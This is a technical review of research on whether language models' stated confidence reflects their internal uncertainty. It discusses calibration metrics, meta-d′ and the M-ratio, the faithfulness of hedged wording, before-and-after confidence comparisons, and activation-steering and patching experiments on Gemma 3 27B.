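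Two signals can be equally useful and still hardly correlate if both are weak. Suppose each has a correlation of 0.3 with correctness and they are otherwise unrelated. Their correlation with each other would then be 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. The translation result is therefore evidence against an exact readout, but it doesn't imply that the stated numbers contain anything profound.

*Oops, Wait* (2026) found strong positive correlations between stated confidence and a token-based measure in reasoning models. That measure covers the whole chain of reasoning, while the translation study looked at the probabilities of the output. A model can take into account several doubtful passages it has just written when it states its confidence, so this correlation does not require access to hidden probabilities.

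The disagreements are most informative when only one signal indicates that the answer may be wrong. On hard questions with ten options, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found the worst overconfidence where accuracy was low and the model stated high confidence even though its probabilities were spread over several options. Confidence measured from those probabilities would have been low.

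In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) compared how likely a model is to generate an answer with how likely it judges that answer to be true. They took ten candidate answers from Qwen3-8B for each of 1,000 trivia questions and computed P(True) for each answer. The answer the model was most likely to generate also had the highest P(True) on only 592 questions. If the model judged answers purely by their generation probability, the two would match on every question. Some of the 408 disagreements may mean little, because P(True) was often close to 1 for several candidates, so tiny differences decided which ranked highest.

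### Hedging that matches the model's uncertainty

Chatbots seldom attach percentages to their answers unless asked. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Gal Yona, Roee Aharoni and Mor Geva, 2024) proposes a way to compare a model's ordinary wording with its uncertainty. The paper calls a reply faithful if it sounds as sure as the model is.

Their measure has two parts. Decisiveness, $\text{dec}(A)$, is the probability that a reader would give to a claim $A$ on the basis of how the reply words it. Intrinsic confidence, $\text{conf}(A)$, is the share of resampled answers that do not contradict the claim. For a reply $R$ that makes $n$ claims,

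$$\text{faithfulness}(R) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{A \in R}\bigl|\text{dec}(A) - \text{conf}(A)\bigr|.$$

If the model that answered "Canberra" seven times out of ten and "Sydney" three times replies "It's Canberra", with a decisiveness of 1, its faithfulness is 0.7. If it replies "I think it's Canberra, but I'm not certain", and readers take that to mean 75% confidence, its faithfulness is 0.95. Too much hedging also lowers the score. The score doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so a model that repeats the same misconception in every sample and states it without hedging is perfectly faithful.

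Yona and colleagues found that chat models usually answered decisively even when their sampled answers conflicted. Prompts that encouraged hedging produced hedges, but these matched the models' intrinsic confidence poorly. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) compared ways of expressing uncertainty in one model. In situations that called for uncertainty, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it used words, 27% when it could decline to answer, and 80% when it chose a number, where 5 meant certain. The model could evidently distinguish many of these situations from those that called for certainty, but its numbers mostly failed to reflect the difference.

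### Near certainty in two incompatible answers

A model may answer A with 100% confidence and, when asked the same question again, answer B with 95% confidence. Podolak and Verma (2025) give this example in *Read Your Own Mind* and credit it to Xiong and colleagues. If A and B cannot both be true, the two numbers cannot come from a single coherent set of beliefs, because they add up to more than 100%.

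Wang and Stengel-Eskin added up Qwen3-8B's P(True) values for ten candidate answers to each question, adjusting for candidates that overlapped in meaning. The total often exceeded 1, and it was higher on average for questions the model had answered wrongly. The researchers attribute this to suggestibility, meaning that a model that has little information about a subject tends to accept whatever claim is in its prompt. For example, a model that has no information about an actor might give a 60% probability that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate conversation, a 60% probability that he was born in 1990.

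They point out that this need not be irrational, because each judgement uses different information. Each conversation contains only one date, and the fact that someone mentioned it may be a reason to believe it. The same could happen with the model's own answers. Once it has written "Sydney", it rates an answer that is already in the text, without access to the "Canberra" it would have written in another sample.

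Two experiments support this by supplying the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) placed each option of a multiple-choice question in either the model's turn or the user's, then asked the model for its confidence. Across six open models, when the option appeared as the model's own answer, average confidence was 18 percentage points higher if stated as a percentage and 27 points higher if stated as a phrase. The options were the same in both conditions and included many the model would never have chosen, so the increase came from how the text attributed the answer, not from any memory of having produced it.

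Kim and Kang had models rate their confidence in answers without saying who had written them. When a model had got a question wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. Models gave the reference answer only 5.6 points more than a plausible wrong one, and in 22% of pairs they gave it less. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) replaced models' wrong answers with correct ones and similarly found that stated confidence depended on which answer was supplied, but little on whether it was correct.

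Matta and colleagues explain that when a model's stated confidences don't add up to 1, its underlying beliefs are incoherent, the stated numbers don't reflect those beliefs faithfully, or both. The sum alone doesn't show which, so none of this proves that the model lacks coherent beliefs.

### Confidence before and after solving

A model that gives its confidence before answering can use only the question and whatever the question brings up, but afterwards it can also use its answer. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) compared confidence before and after answering in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles. Each model first estimated its chance of solving a problem, with instructions not to attempt it. It then solved the problem with written reasoning. Finally, it received the problem together with its answer and estimated the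 probability that the answer was correct.

| | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.567 | 0.606 | 0.195 | 0.194 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.719 | 0.751 | 0.381 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.679 | 0.690 | 0.483 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.656 | 0.703 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.500 | 0.791 | 0.188 | 0.108 |
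| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.767 | 0.695 | 0.341 | 0.472 |

AUROC rose in five of the six cases, but only Claude's improvement in mathematics is clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty. Before Claude solved the problems, its confidence was no better than chance at picking out the ones it would get right. Afterwards it was fairly good, so Claude must have used something in the solution. It may have used something quite superficial, such as whether the solution was finished. Kale limited replies to 450 tokens, so some solutions to hard problems may have stopped before reaching an answer, and any reader would rate those as probably wrong.

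The other cases suggest that the models' confidence reflected mostly information about correctness that was already available from the question. On logic puzzles, GPT-5.4 lowered its confidence to a more realistic level after seeing its answers, and its ECE fell by 0.197. But its AUROC rose by only 0.011, so it became hardly any better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

Kumaran and colleagues found a larger role for the answer when they examined Gemma's activations. Activations just before the answer explained about 20% of the variance in the model's stated confidence, and activations just after it explained about 75%. This is compatible with Kale's finding because Kale measured how well confidence predicts correctness, while Kumaran and colleagues measured how well activations predict confidence. The answer can change a model's confidence without making that confidence a better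 predictor of correctness.

Podolak and Verma varied the amount of reasoning that came before the answer. They gave 270 questions to a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and compared its stated confidence with semantic entropy, a measure of how widely sampled answers vary in meaning. If a share $p_i$ of the samples gives answer $i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Semantic entropy is 0 when ten sampled answers are identical, and 0.88 bits when seven are Canberra and three are Sydney. Without reasoning, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.88 for semantic entropy based on ten samples. On factual questions, about 200 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.66 to 0.84, while accuracy rose only from 51% to 53%.

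Podolak and Verma then gave the reasoning to GPT-4o-mini and asked it to predict which answer DeepSeek would give. The uncertainty of these predictions identified DeepSeek's errors almost as well as DeepSeek's own stated confidence did (AUROC 0.841 against 0.851). They conclude that DeepSeek has no hidden estimate of its uncertainty to draw on and has to explore the alternatives in writing before stating its confidence.

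That conclusion goes further than the results allow. The prompt told DeepSeek to reason about both its answer and its confidence, so the text would have contained explicit remarks about confidence for GPT-4o-mini to read. The AUROC of 0.66 with no reasoning is weak, but better than chance. The rank correlation between the two models' signals was only 0.57, so DeepSeek's number may depend on things that GPT-4o-mini did not pick up. The experiment does show that another model given the same text can do about as well, so good discrimination after long reasoning is poor evidence of privileged access.

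### When the question changes the state

All these comparisons assume that asking a model for a number doesn't change what is being measured. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested that assumption for four affective states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They did not study confidence in answers, but they also asked a model to rate itself with a number.

The researchers generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight open models, which ranged from 1 to 27 billion parameters. For each state they built a probe, a direction in the model's activations that separates, for example, happy replies from sad ones. After every turn they asked the model to rate its state from 0 to 9. They compared this rating with the probe's reading over the reply just before the question, and with its reading just before the model gave its number.

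The ratings were only weakly related to the probe readings taken before the rating question. Where the two had a clear positive association, these earlier readings explained an average of 2.0% of the variance in the ratings, compared with 13.6% for readings taken after the question. Over a conversation, average ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the probe readings fell. Asking for a rating shifted the readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from their value at the start of an ordinary next reply, and asking about the length of the previous reply shifted them just as far.

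When Martorell and Bianchi shifted a model's activations along a probe's direction, the rating changed as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But in only 9 of the 32 was a rating more closely associated with the probe for the same state than with the other three probes. A model's ratings of itself were also associated with its ratings of the user almost as strongly as with its ratings of "the assistant". Larger models did not track the earlier state any better than smaller ones.

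The probes may detect the emotional tone of the text rather than a state of the model, and the reading taken after the question may partly reflect the number the model is about to give. Confidence is also easier to check, because an answer is right or wrong whatever the model reports. Still, the study is a reason to interpret a weak correlation between stated confidence and an earlier signal carefully, because the model may be reporting something real that formed only when someone asked.

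### Separate evaluation or noisy report

A weak correlation between stated confidence and answer probability is consistent with two different explanations. The model might evaluate its answer separately, using information that the answer probability lacks, or it might use the answer probability but report it inaccurately.

A standard formula from psychological testing shows how much bad reporting can hide. If two measurements have reliabilities $\rho_S$ and $\rho_P$, where 1 means no random error, then

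$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_S\,\rho_P}.$$

In the Qwen2.5 models that Ghosh and colleagues tested, confidence given as a number and confidence given as a label had a rank correlation of 0.13. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that 0.13 is the reliability of stated confidence and that answer probability is measured without error. Then even if stated confidence were just answer probability plus random noise, the two would have a correlation of only √0.13, or about 0.36. The token-based measures that explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's stated confidence correspond to a correlation of about 0.32. Gemma may report confidence more reliably than Qwen2.5, but a correlation of that size is not enough to rule out that its stated confidence is a noisy report of answer probability.

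Asking the same question repeatedly can reveal random error but not systematic error. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) had models analyse the same answer several times and found that their confidence usually varied little. But the confidence of a model that always states 95% wouldn't vary at all, even if the model were often wrong.

A more useful test is whether stated confidence improves predictions of correctness when the other signal is already available. It couldn't if it were just the answer probability plus random error. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) tested this with a different signal, computed from the model's written reasoning. On one set of difficult exam questions, Claude's repeated ratings were stable, and adding its stated confidence raised AUROC by 0.112. On another set, where its ratings varied most, the gain was 0.006. Gemini's stated confidence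 on medical questions had an AUROC of 0.751 by itself but added only 0.002, so nearly everything useful in it was already in the other signal.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin's results also suggest that stated confidence carries some information that consistency does not. They divided a model's confidence in its answer by its total confidence in that answer and its rivals, then averaged the result with consistency. This combination did better with ten calls to the model than consistency alone did with a hundred, so the model's judgements of the rival answers added something that more sampling could not. Any capable reader may still be able to make that kind of judgement, since the model was assessing written claims one at a time.

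## Separating monitoring from task ability by statistics

A model's confidence can separate its right answers from its wrong ones well because the model monitors itself well or because it is good at the task. Psychologists faced the same ambiguity when studying people, and developed statistics that compare the information in a person's confidence with the information in their answers. *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapted this approach to language models, and several studies from 2026 have applied the psychologists' measure, meta-d′, to newer models.

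### Why AUROC falls when a task gets harder

The model in the earlier example answers yes or no by the sign of a single noisy number $x$, whose mean is +1 or −1, and reports "high" confidence if $x$ is more than 1 away from zero. Halving the two means to +0.5 and −0.5, with everything else unchanged, makes the task harder.

| | Means of +1 and −1 | Means of +0.5 and −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.1% | 69.1% |
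| Share of right answers with "high" confidence | 59.4% | 44.6% |
| Share of wrong answers with "high" confidence | 14.3% | 21.7% |
| AUROC | 0.73 | 0.61 |

Both columns use the same rule for reporting confidence, and the rule uses the exact value of $x$. AUROC fell because $x$ itself became less informative. As Guggenmos (2021) points out in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, more of the answers are guesses when a task is harder.

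The effect is large in people. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures on data from experiments in which people made simple visual judgements and rated their confidence. AUROC was on average 2.3 standard deviations higher on the easiest version of a task than on the hardest, although there is little reason to think that a fainter image makes people worse at monitoring themselves.

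### d′, meta-d′ and their ratio

Signal detection theory describes a choice between two answers, A and B, in the same way as the example. The evidence $x$ follows one bell curve when A is right and another when B is right, both with a variance of 1, and the distance between their centres is d′ ("d-prime"). Nobody has to observe $x$ to estimate this distance, because the answers are enough:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F).$$

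$H$ is the fraction of the time the model answers B when B is right, and $F$ is the fraction of the time it answers B when A is right. The function $z$ turns a fraction into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.841)$ is 1. In the easier version of the example, with "yes" as B, $H$ is 0.841 and $F$ is 0.159, so d′ is 1 − (−1), or 2. In the harder version, d′ is 1. Leaning towards "yes" raises both $H$ and $F$ but in theory leaves d′ unchanged.

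Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the recorded confidence ratings. An ideal observer draws its confidence from the same $x$ as its answer, with no further noise. Researchers estimate meta-d′ from how the ratings are distributed across right and wrong answers, then divide it by d′ to get the M-ratio, also called metacognitive efficiency.

The ratio is 1 in both columns of the table because the model's confidence uses all the information in $x$. Another model could be right 84.1% of the time but report "high" confidence for 44.6% of its right answers and 21.7% of its wrong ones, perhaps because noise enters between the evidence and the report. Its AUROC would be 0.61, the same as the weaker model's in the table. An ideal observer with a d′ of 1 would produce these ratings, but this model's d′ is 2, so its ratio is 0.5. The ratio therefore distinguishes poor use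 of strong evidence from full use of weak evidence, which AUROC can't do.

The ratio can also exceed 1 when confidence reflects information that did not affect the answer, such as the evidence that arrives after a choice in Fleming and Daw's postdecisional model.

### How Wang and colleagues compute their score

Wang and colleagues tested LLaMA 2 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight sets of questions covering mathematics, common sense, logic and dates, medicine, and business ethics. Signal detection theory requires two alternatives, so they paired the correct option of each multiple-choice question with each wrong one. They asked every pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first option. This turns a four-option question into six questions, though these provide less information than six separate questions would.

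The researchers measured confidence with six methods from the groups of Tian and Xiong. Three ask the model to state its confidence (using the plain, step-by-step and several-guesses prompts), and three measure consistency over repeated answers. They then sorted the confidence values into a few ratings, for example with bins of equal width, and made a table that counts the right and wrong A answers and the right and wrong B answers for each rating.

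The answers alone give the model's actual task ability, $\hat{d}$, by the formula for d′. The ratings give the ability that an optimal monitor would have required. To find it, the researchers turn each row of the table into shares, so that the row for right A answers, say, records how those answers spread over the ratings and no longer how many there were. They then take an ideal observer with an adjustable distance $d$ and an adjustable set of confidence thresholds, and look for the values that bring its predicted shares closest to the observed ones. (The paper's formula asks for the largest difference between the two, evidently a slip.) The threshold between A and B stays where the model's answers put it. The distance at the best fit is $d^*$, and the score is

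$$MC = \frac{d^*}{\hat{d}}.$$

During the fit, the researchers impose what they call the optimal metacognition constraint. For A answers and B answers separately, accuracy must rise with every step up in confidence:

$$\text{acc}^{\,i+1} > \text{acc}^{\,i}.$$

This constraint adds very little, although they present it as what makes the fitted observer optimal. If two bell curves are equally wide, evidence further to one side always favours that side more strongly, so accuracy rises with the rating as long as $d$ is positive and the thresholds are in order. The fitted observer is optimal because they assume that its confidence comes straight from $x$. The usual method for fitting meta-d′ makes the same assumption and also puts the thresholds in order.

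The score is therefore almost identical to the psychologists' ratio. Servajean and Servajean (2026) make this point in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* and regret the new terminology, which they think hides the connection between the two fields.

These are the average scores over the eight datasets:

| | Plain prompt | Several guesses | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 70B | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
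| GPT-3.5 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

For GPT-3.5, the step-by-step prompt gave 0.38, while sampling with reworded questions and sampling with misleading hints each gave 0.56. Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger models have stronger metacognition. They also plotted the nine scores in the table beside the same models' results on a task that lets them decline a question, and the lines rise and fall together. They take this as a sign that better metacognition could reduce hallucination. But the nine points come from only three models, and GPT-4 would probably beat LLaMA 2 on both tasks even if the abilities they test were unrelated.

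### Does a steady score show that the two abilities are separate?

Wang and colleagues argue that their score separates metacognition from task ability because it hardly changes across datasets. Some of the datasets are much harder for GPT-3.5 than others, so a measure that still depended on ability should vary. With the plain prompt, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation across datasets divided by the mean) was 0.009 for their score, 0.40 for the Brier score, 0.63 for ECE and 0.73 for AUROC. The eight values of their score ranged from 0.3188 to 0.3276.

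A good measure should vary little on this test, but a procedure that returned 0.32 for any data would not vary at all. A second test is therefore needed to check whether the score changes when the confidence gets worse. Rahnev devised one for human data. He picked 2% of the trials, lowered the confidence by one point where the person had been right and raised it by one point where they had been wrong. In one large dataset, this reduced meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.98. Altering 4% of the trials reduced it to 0.84, and altering 6% reduced it to 0.72. All 17 measures passed this second test.

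The score from Wang's group differs between models and between ways of obtaining the confidence, but within one model and method it varies less than we would expect from chance alone. Servajean and Servajean estimated a ratio of 0.87 for GPT-5 on one task, with a 95% interval of 0.81 to 0.92 even after 10,000 trials. If GPT-3.5 had exactly the same true ratio on all eight datasets, eight estimates of that precision would typically differ by several hundredths, but the published ones differ by less than one hundredth. Something common to all the datasets may be keeping the score nearly constant, perhaps the way the confidences fall into bins or the starting values of the fit.

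The comparison figure for AUROC, a coefficient of variation of 0.73, is also odd. Eight values between 0.5 and 1 can't have a coefficient of variation above about 0.38, so GPT-3.5's confidence must have been much worse than chance on some datasets. That is possible, but Xiong and colleagues had found that the same model's confidence was slightly better than chance on average with a plain prompt.

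The ranking of the models also doesn't show that the score separates monitoring from task ability. GPT-4 ranks above GPT-3.5, which ranks above LLaMA 2, and the order would be the same if the score still contained some task ability. It would be more convincing to make a task harder for one model without changing its confidence, as in the example with $x$, and show that the ratio stays the same, but that deliberately scrambling the confidences lowers it.

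### One model, several scores

GPT-4's score doubles from 0.36 to 0.72, and GPT-3.5's nearly doubles, when the researchers sample repeatedly instead of asking for a number. If the score measured an ability of the model, it should not depend so heavily on how the data are collected. It describes a model together with the procedure used to elicit its confidence. The paper's notation is more precise than its text on this point, because it attaches the elicitation method to the model's name.

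With repeated sampling, the researcher computes the confidence by counting matching answers, and the model never evaluates any of them. A loaded die that lands on six in nine throws out of ten has a consistency of 0.9, which is a fact about the die, but the die isn't monitoring itself. The study's highest scores for "metacognitive ability" therefore come from the method that requires the least metacognition. These scores are good evidence that the models' answers vary more when the models are wrong, as Xiong and colleagues had found on arithmetic.

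The binning may explain part of the gap. With the plain prompt, nearly all the confidences Xiong and colleagues collected were between 80% and 100%. With five bins of equal width, almost all of them would get the top rating, and the fit could not use any differences between 80% and 99%.

The scale on which a model gives its number matters too. Dai and Wang asked for confidence on several scales and computed meta-d′ and the ratio for each, averaged over exam questions, arithmetic problems and common misconceptions. These are the ratios for four of their models:

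| | 0–5 | 0–20 | 0–100 | 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| LLaMA-4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

All seven models tested on this point had a higher ratio with the 0–20 scale than with 0–100, while their accuracy stayed about the same. Six levels seem too few to express the differences, and 101 levels bring no benefit because the models use only 15 to 28 of them. On the 60–100 scale, the models kept giving numbers near the top instead of spreading their answers over the new range. The advantage of 0–20 held when the researchers changed the temperature or the prompt wording in the models they rechecked.

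The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. Dai and Wang rescale every number to lie between 0 and 1 and count it as high confidence if it exceeds 0.9 or, in a second version, 0.95. A reply of 95 becomes 0.95 on the 0–100 scale but 0.875 on the 60–100 scale, so the same reply can count as high on one and low on the other. Their formula for d′ also uses the confidence attached to right and wrong answers, where the standard formula uses the answers themselves, so the denominator of their ratio is not task ability in the usual sense. The scale changes how much of the available information reaches the reader, but it would be implausible to say that GPT-5.2 knows itself better when it rates its confidence out of 20.

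### Newer models on two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean applied the standard method to tasks that suit it. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. The models gave each judgment and a confidence rating from 1 to 5 in the same reply. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the other two.

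| | d′ | Ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative: GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.874 |
| Positive or negative: DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.805 |
| Positive or negative: Mistral | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.852 |
| Speech or writing: GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.726 |
| Speech or writing: DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.629 |
| Speech or writing: Mistral | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.668 |
| Missing "the": GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.772 |
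| Missing "the": DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.565 |
| Missing "the": Mistral | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.546 |

AUROC followed d′ closely over the nine rows, with a rank correlation of 0.9. DeepSeek's confidence is good on the first task and close to useless on the last when measured by AUROC, but its ratio barely changes. This suggests that DeepSeek used its evidence about equally well on both tasks but had much less of it when looking for a missing "the". The two measures can also produce opposite rankings, as when DeepSeek on the first task has a higher AUROC than Mistral on the second (0.805 against 0.668) but a lower ratio (0.69 against 0.77).

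The ratios for GPT-5 and DeepSeek did not differ significantly between tasks, but Mistral's fell from 0.90 to 0.69. That drop is another reason to be surprised that Wang and colleagues obtained near-identical scores on eight quite different datasets.

In further experiments, Servajean and Servajean told the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk. They measured the effect with the threshold $c$, the value of $x$ at which a model switches from one answer to the other. On the speech-or-writing task, GPT-5's threshold was −0.13 with no warning. It moved to −1.21 when one answer was risky and to 1.00 when the other was, each time making the risky answer rarer. DeepSeek's and Mistral's thresholds mostly moved in the sensible direction too, but less far. The models evidently had graded evidence and could require more of it before giving a risky answer. The model in the example, which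 has nothing inside it except $x$, could do the same by saying yes only when $x$ is above 1.

### Open-ended questions and the gain from abstention

Most questions people ask a chatbot do not have two options. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) explains why meta-d′ does not work for these questions. Computing d′ requires a choice between A and B, and a model that can give any answer does not make one. A researcher can treat "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives, but then d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of confidence and correctness, and their ratio is close to 1 whatever the model does. An earlier version of the paper used this ratio.

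The current version uses a measure from information theory:

$$\text{meta-}I_{2r} = \frac{I(\text{correct};\ \text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}.$$

$H$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an answer is right, and $I$ is the amount by which knowing the confidence reduces it. The ratio $I/H$ is 0 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if it removes all doubt. Cacioli applied this measure to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the average log-probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence, so these results concern answer probability and not stated confidence.

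On trivia questions, the measure ranged from 0.151 for Gemma 2 to 0.300 for the base version of Llama 3. It matters for abstention, where a system answers only if it is confident enough. When Cacioli kept the half of the answers with the highest confidence, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0% for the Llama base model and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma. The four models ranked in the same order by this gain as by the measure, whereas accuracy did not predict the gain. The close match is not very surprising, since there were only four models and both quantities come from the same confidences and the same marks. Still, selecting answers by confidence helped Gemma less than the Llama base model, even though Gemma was more accurate.

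Earlier versions of the paper reported that the least accurate model had the most informative confidence and the most accurate model the least. That finding came largely from an automatic marker that rejected correct answers inside longer sentences. It had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Correcting the marking raised Mistral's measured accuracy from 42.7% to 56.0% and moved its confidence from the most informative of the four to the third. Comparing models by these statistics requires marking that is equally fair to all of them.

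The new measure avoids the assumptions of meta-d′, but like the scores it was meant to improve on, it is still affected by task ability. In the example with $x$, it falls from 0.13 to 0.04 when the means are halved, a steeper drop than AUROC's. Cacioli reports that it ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC on both sets of questions. It is still useful for choosing a model whose confidence one wants to act on.

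### What remains of task ability in the ratio

Even on two-choice tasks, the ratio is only approximately independent of ability. Guggenmos analysed a public collection of confidence experiments with nearly 7,000 participants and found that the ratio fell by about 0.08 for each increase of 1 in d′. Rahnev found a small effect in the same direction, about −0.18 standard deviations between hard and easy versions of a task, far less than the 2.3 for AUROC. He still recommends the ratio as a default. But a language model's ability varies more from task to task than that of participants in a well-run experiment. Mistral's d′ differs by about 2 between its easiest and hardest tasks. If the human slope applied to language models, that difference alone would change the ratio by about 0.16. Several of the differences between models in the table above are no larger.

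The ratio is also noisy. Rahnev tested the same people on different days and found that their ratios, each estimated from 400 trials, had a test-retest reliability of only 0.42. Guggenmos found negative ratios in 2.4% of people even with at least 400 trials each. The estimates also become unstable when d′ is low. Researchers can remove most of this noise by giving a language model 10,000 trials, but many published comparisons use a few hundred questions. *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* reports that a person's ratio also changes with how cautious they are, meaning how much evidence they wait for before deciding. The nearest equivalent in a language model may be the length of its reasoning.

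The most serious problem for benchmarks is probably that they mix easy and hard questions. Rahnev advises researchers to use a single level of difficulty, because mixing levels inflates the ratio. In the example, suppose 500 questions come from the easier version and 500 from the harder one, and the model reports "high" confidence on every easy question and "low" on every hard one, without using $x$. Overall accuracy is 76.6%, which corresponds to a d′ of 1.45. The model reports "high" confidence on 54.9% of its right answers and 34.0% of its wrong ones. An ideal observer would need a d′ of about 0.87 to match those rates, so the ratio is 0.60.

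This model has no access to its own state when it reports its confidence, yet its ratio is higher than the 0.56 that GPT-4 reached with several guesses. Ordinary test questions and the sentences that Servajean and Servajean used both vary in difficulty, so a model with a respectable ratio may be estimating difficulty from the question rather than monitoring its own state.

### Two processes with the same ratio

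If someone solved all these problems and measured a ratio of exactly 1, the confidence would contain as much information about correctness as the evidence behind the answer could supply. The simplest explanation would be that a single signal determines both the answer and the confidence, which is the first-order account.

Some models appear to have such a signal. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested models that accept images on simple visual choices about contrast, size and shape, and measured the difference between the raw scores the network gives to the two possible answers. In Qwen 2.5 7B, answers with a larger difference were more likely to be right, even among images of equal difficulty. As the images got easier, the difference grew for right answers and shrank for wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues conclude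 that in these tasks the scores behave like a readout of one internal decision variable, from which both the choice and the confidence could in principle be computed. They stress that showing a signal predicts correctness is not enough to establish what it represents. On a complex visual reasoning task, the difference still predicted correctness, but the full pattern did not appear.

Rahnev warns against assuming that a ratio below 1 means information was lost between a deciding system and a monitoring one. Noise in the thresholds for "high" and "low" confidence would also lower the ratio, and some researchers doubt that there are two systems. Servajean and Servajean explicitly make no claim about whether the models they tested monitor themselves or only imitate people who do.

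The statistics separate two levels of performance, one at the task and one at telling right answers from wrong, but not two processes. Extending the example shows this. Suppose the model has a real monitor, a second signal $y$ with the same means of +1 and −1 but with independent noise whose standard deviation is 1.53 instead of 1. The answer still depends only on $x$. The confidence now depends only on the answer and on $y$, and it is "high" whenever $y$ favours the chosen answer by more than 0.63. Over 1,000 questions, this system is expected to give 500 right and 23 wrong answers with "high" confidence, and 341 right and 136 wrong answers with "low" confidence. The original model, which had no monitor, has the same expected counts. AUROC, meta-d′ and the ratio are therefore the same for both, as is any other statistic computed from the answers and ratings. A researcher could distinguish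 the two systems only by disturbing $y$ while leaving $x$ alone, which would change the monitored system's confidence but not its answers.

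## Interventions inside the model

When developers publish a model's weights, researchers can alter one of its internal signals and see whether its answers or confidence change. The most detailed study of this kind, by Kumaran and colleagues, examines how Gemma 3 27B computes its stated confidence.

### The tools

A transformer computes a long list of numbers for every token of its text and updates the list at each layer of the network. These numbers are its activations. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and 5,376 numbers per token. A mechanism called attention lets the computation at one token draw on earlier tokens, but never on later ones. Researchers use five main methods to study activations:

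- A linear probe predicts something, such as the stated confidence, from a weighted sum of the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that point, but not that the model uses it.
- Steering adds a fixed pattern to the activations, such as the average difference between high-confidence and low-confidence cases. If the output shifts as expected, the pattern can influence it.
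- Patching copies activations from one run into another. Researchers usually damage the input, restore the original activations at a single place, and see how much of the original behaviour returns.
- Noising replaces the activations at one place with an average over many cases, to see whether the behaviour suffers.
- Attention blocking stops one token from drawing on another, which helps to trace the route that information takes.

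### When the confidence forms

Kumaran and colleagues compared two hypotheses about when a model assesses its confidence. Under the "just-in-time" hypothesis, the model computes its confidence only when prompted for it, by looking back at the question and answer. Under "cached retrieval", the model forms an assessment as soon as the answer is complete and retrieves it when it has to give a rating.

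Gemma first answered 7,858 trivia questions, 77.4% of them correctly. The researchers then showed it each question with its answer and asked it to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without any reasoning. The ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, so they carried some information about correctness that the researchers could try to trace inside the model.

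This second prompt has a line break after the answer, then the instructions about confidence, and finally the word "Confidence" and a colon. The activations at the line break can therefore depend on the question and the answer but not on the request for a rating. If those activations already represent confidence in a form that affects the rating, that representation formed before the request.

| Position | Steering | Restoring it after damage to the answer | Replacing it with an average |
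|---|---|---|---|
| Colon just before the answer | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Line break after the answer | Strong, peaking at layers 21–25 | Partial recovery, peaking at layer 25 | Partial disruption |
| Next token after the line break | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Final colon | Strong, peaking at layers 30–35 | Nearly full recovery, after layer 30 | Partial disruption, after layer 30 |

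The steering pattern came from 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance". All 50 were correct, so the pattern can't simply be the difference between right and wrong answers. Adding the pattern at the line break raised Gemma's ratings, and adding its reverse lowered them. The line break has its effect about ten layers before the final colon does, as one would expect if the confidence forms at the line break and then moves to the place where the model states it.

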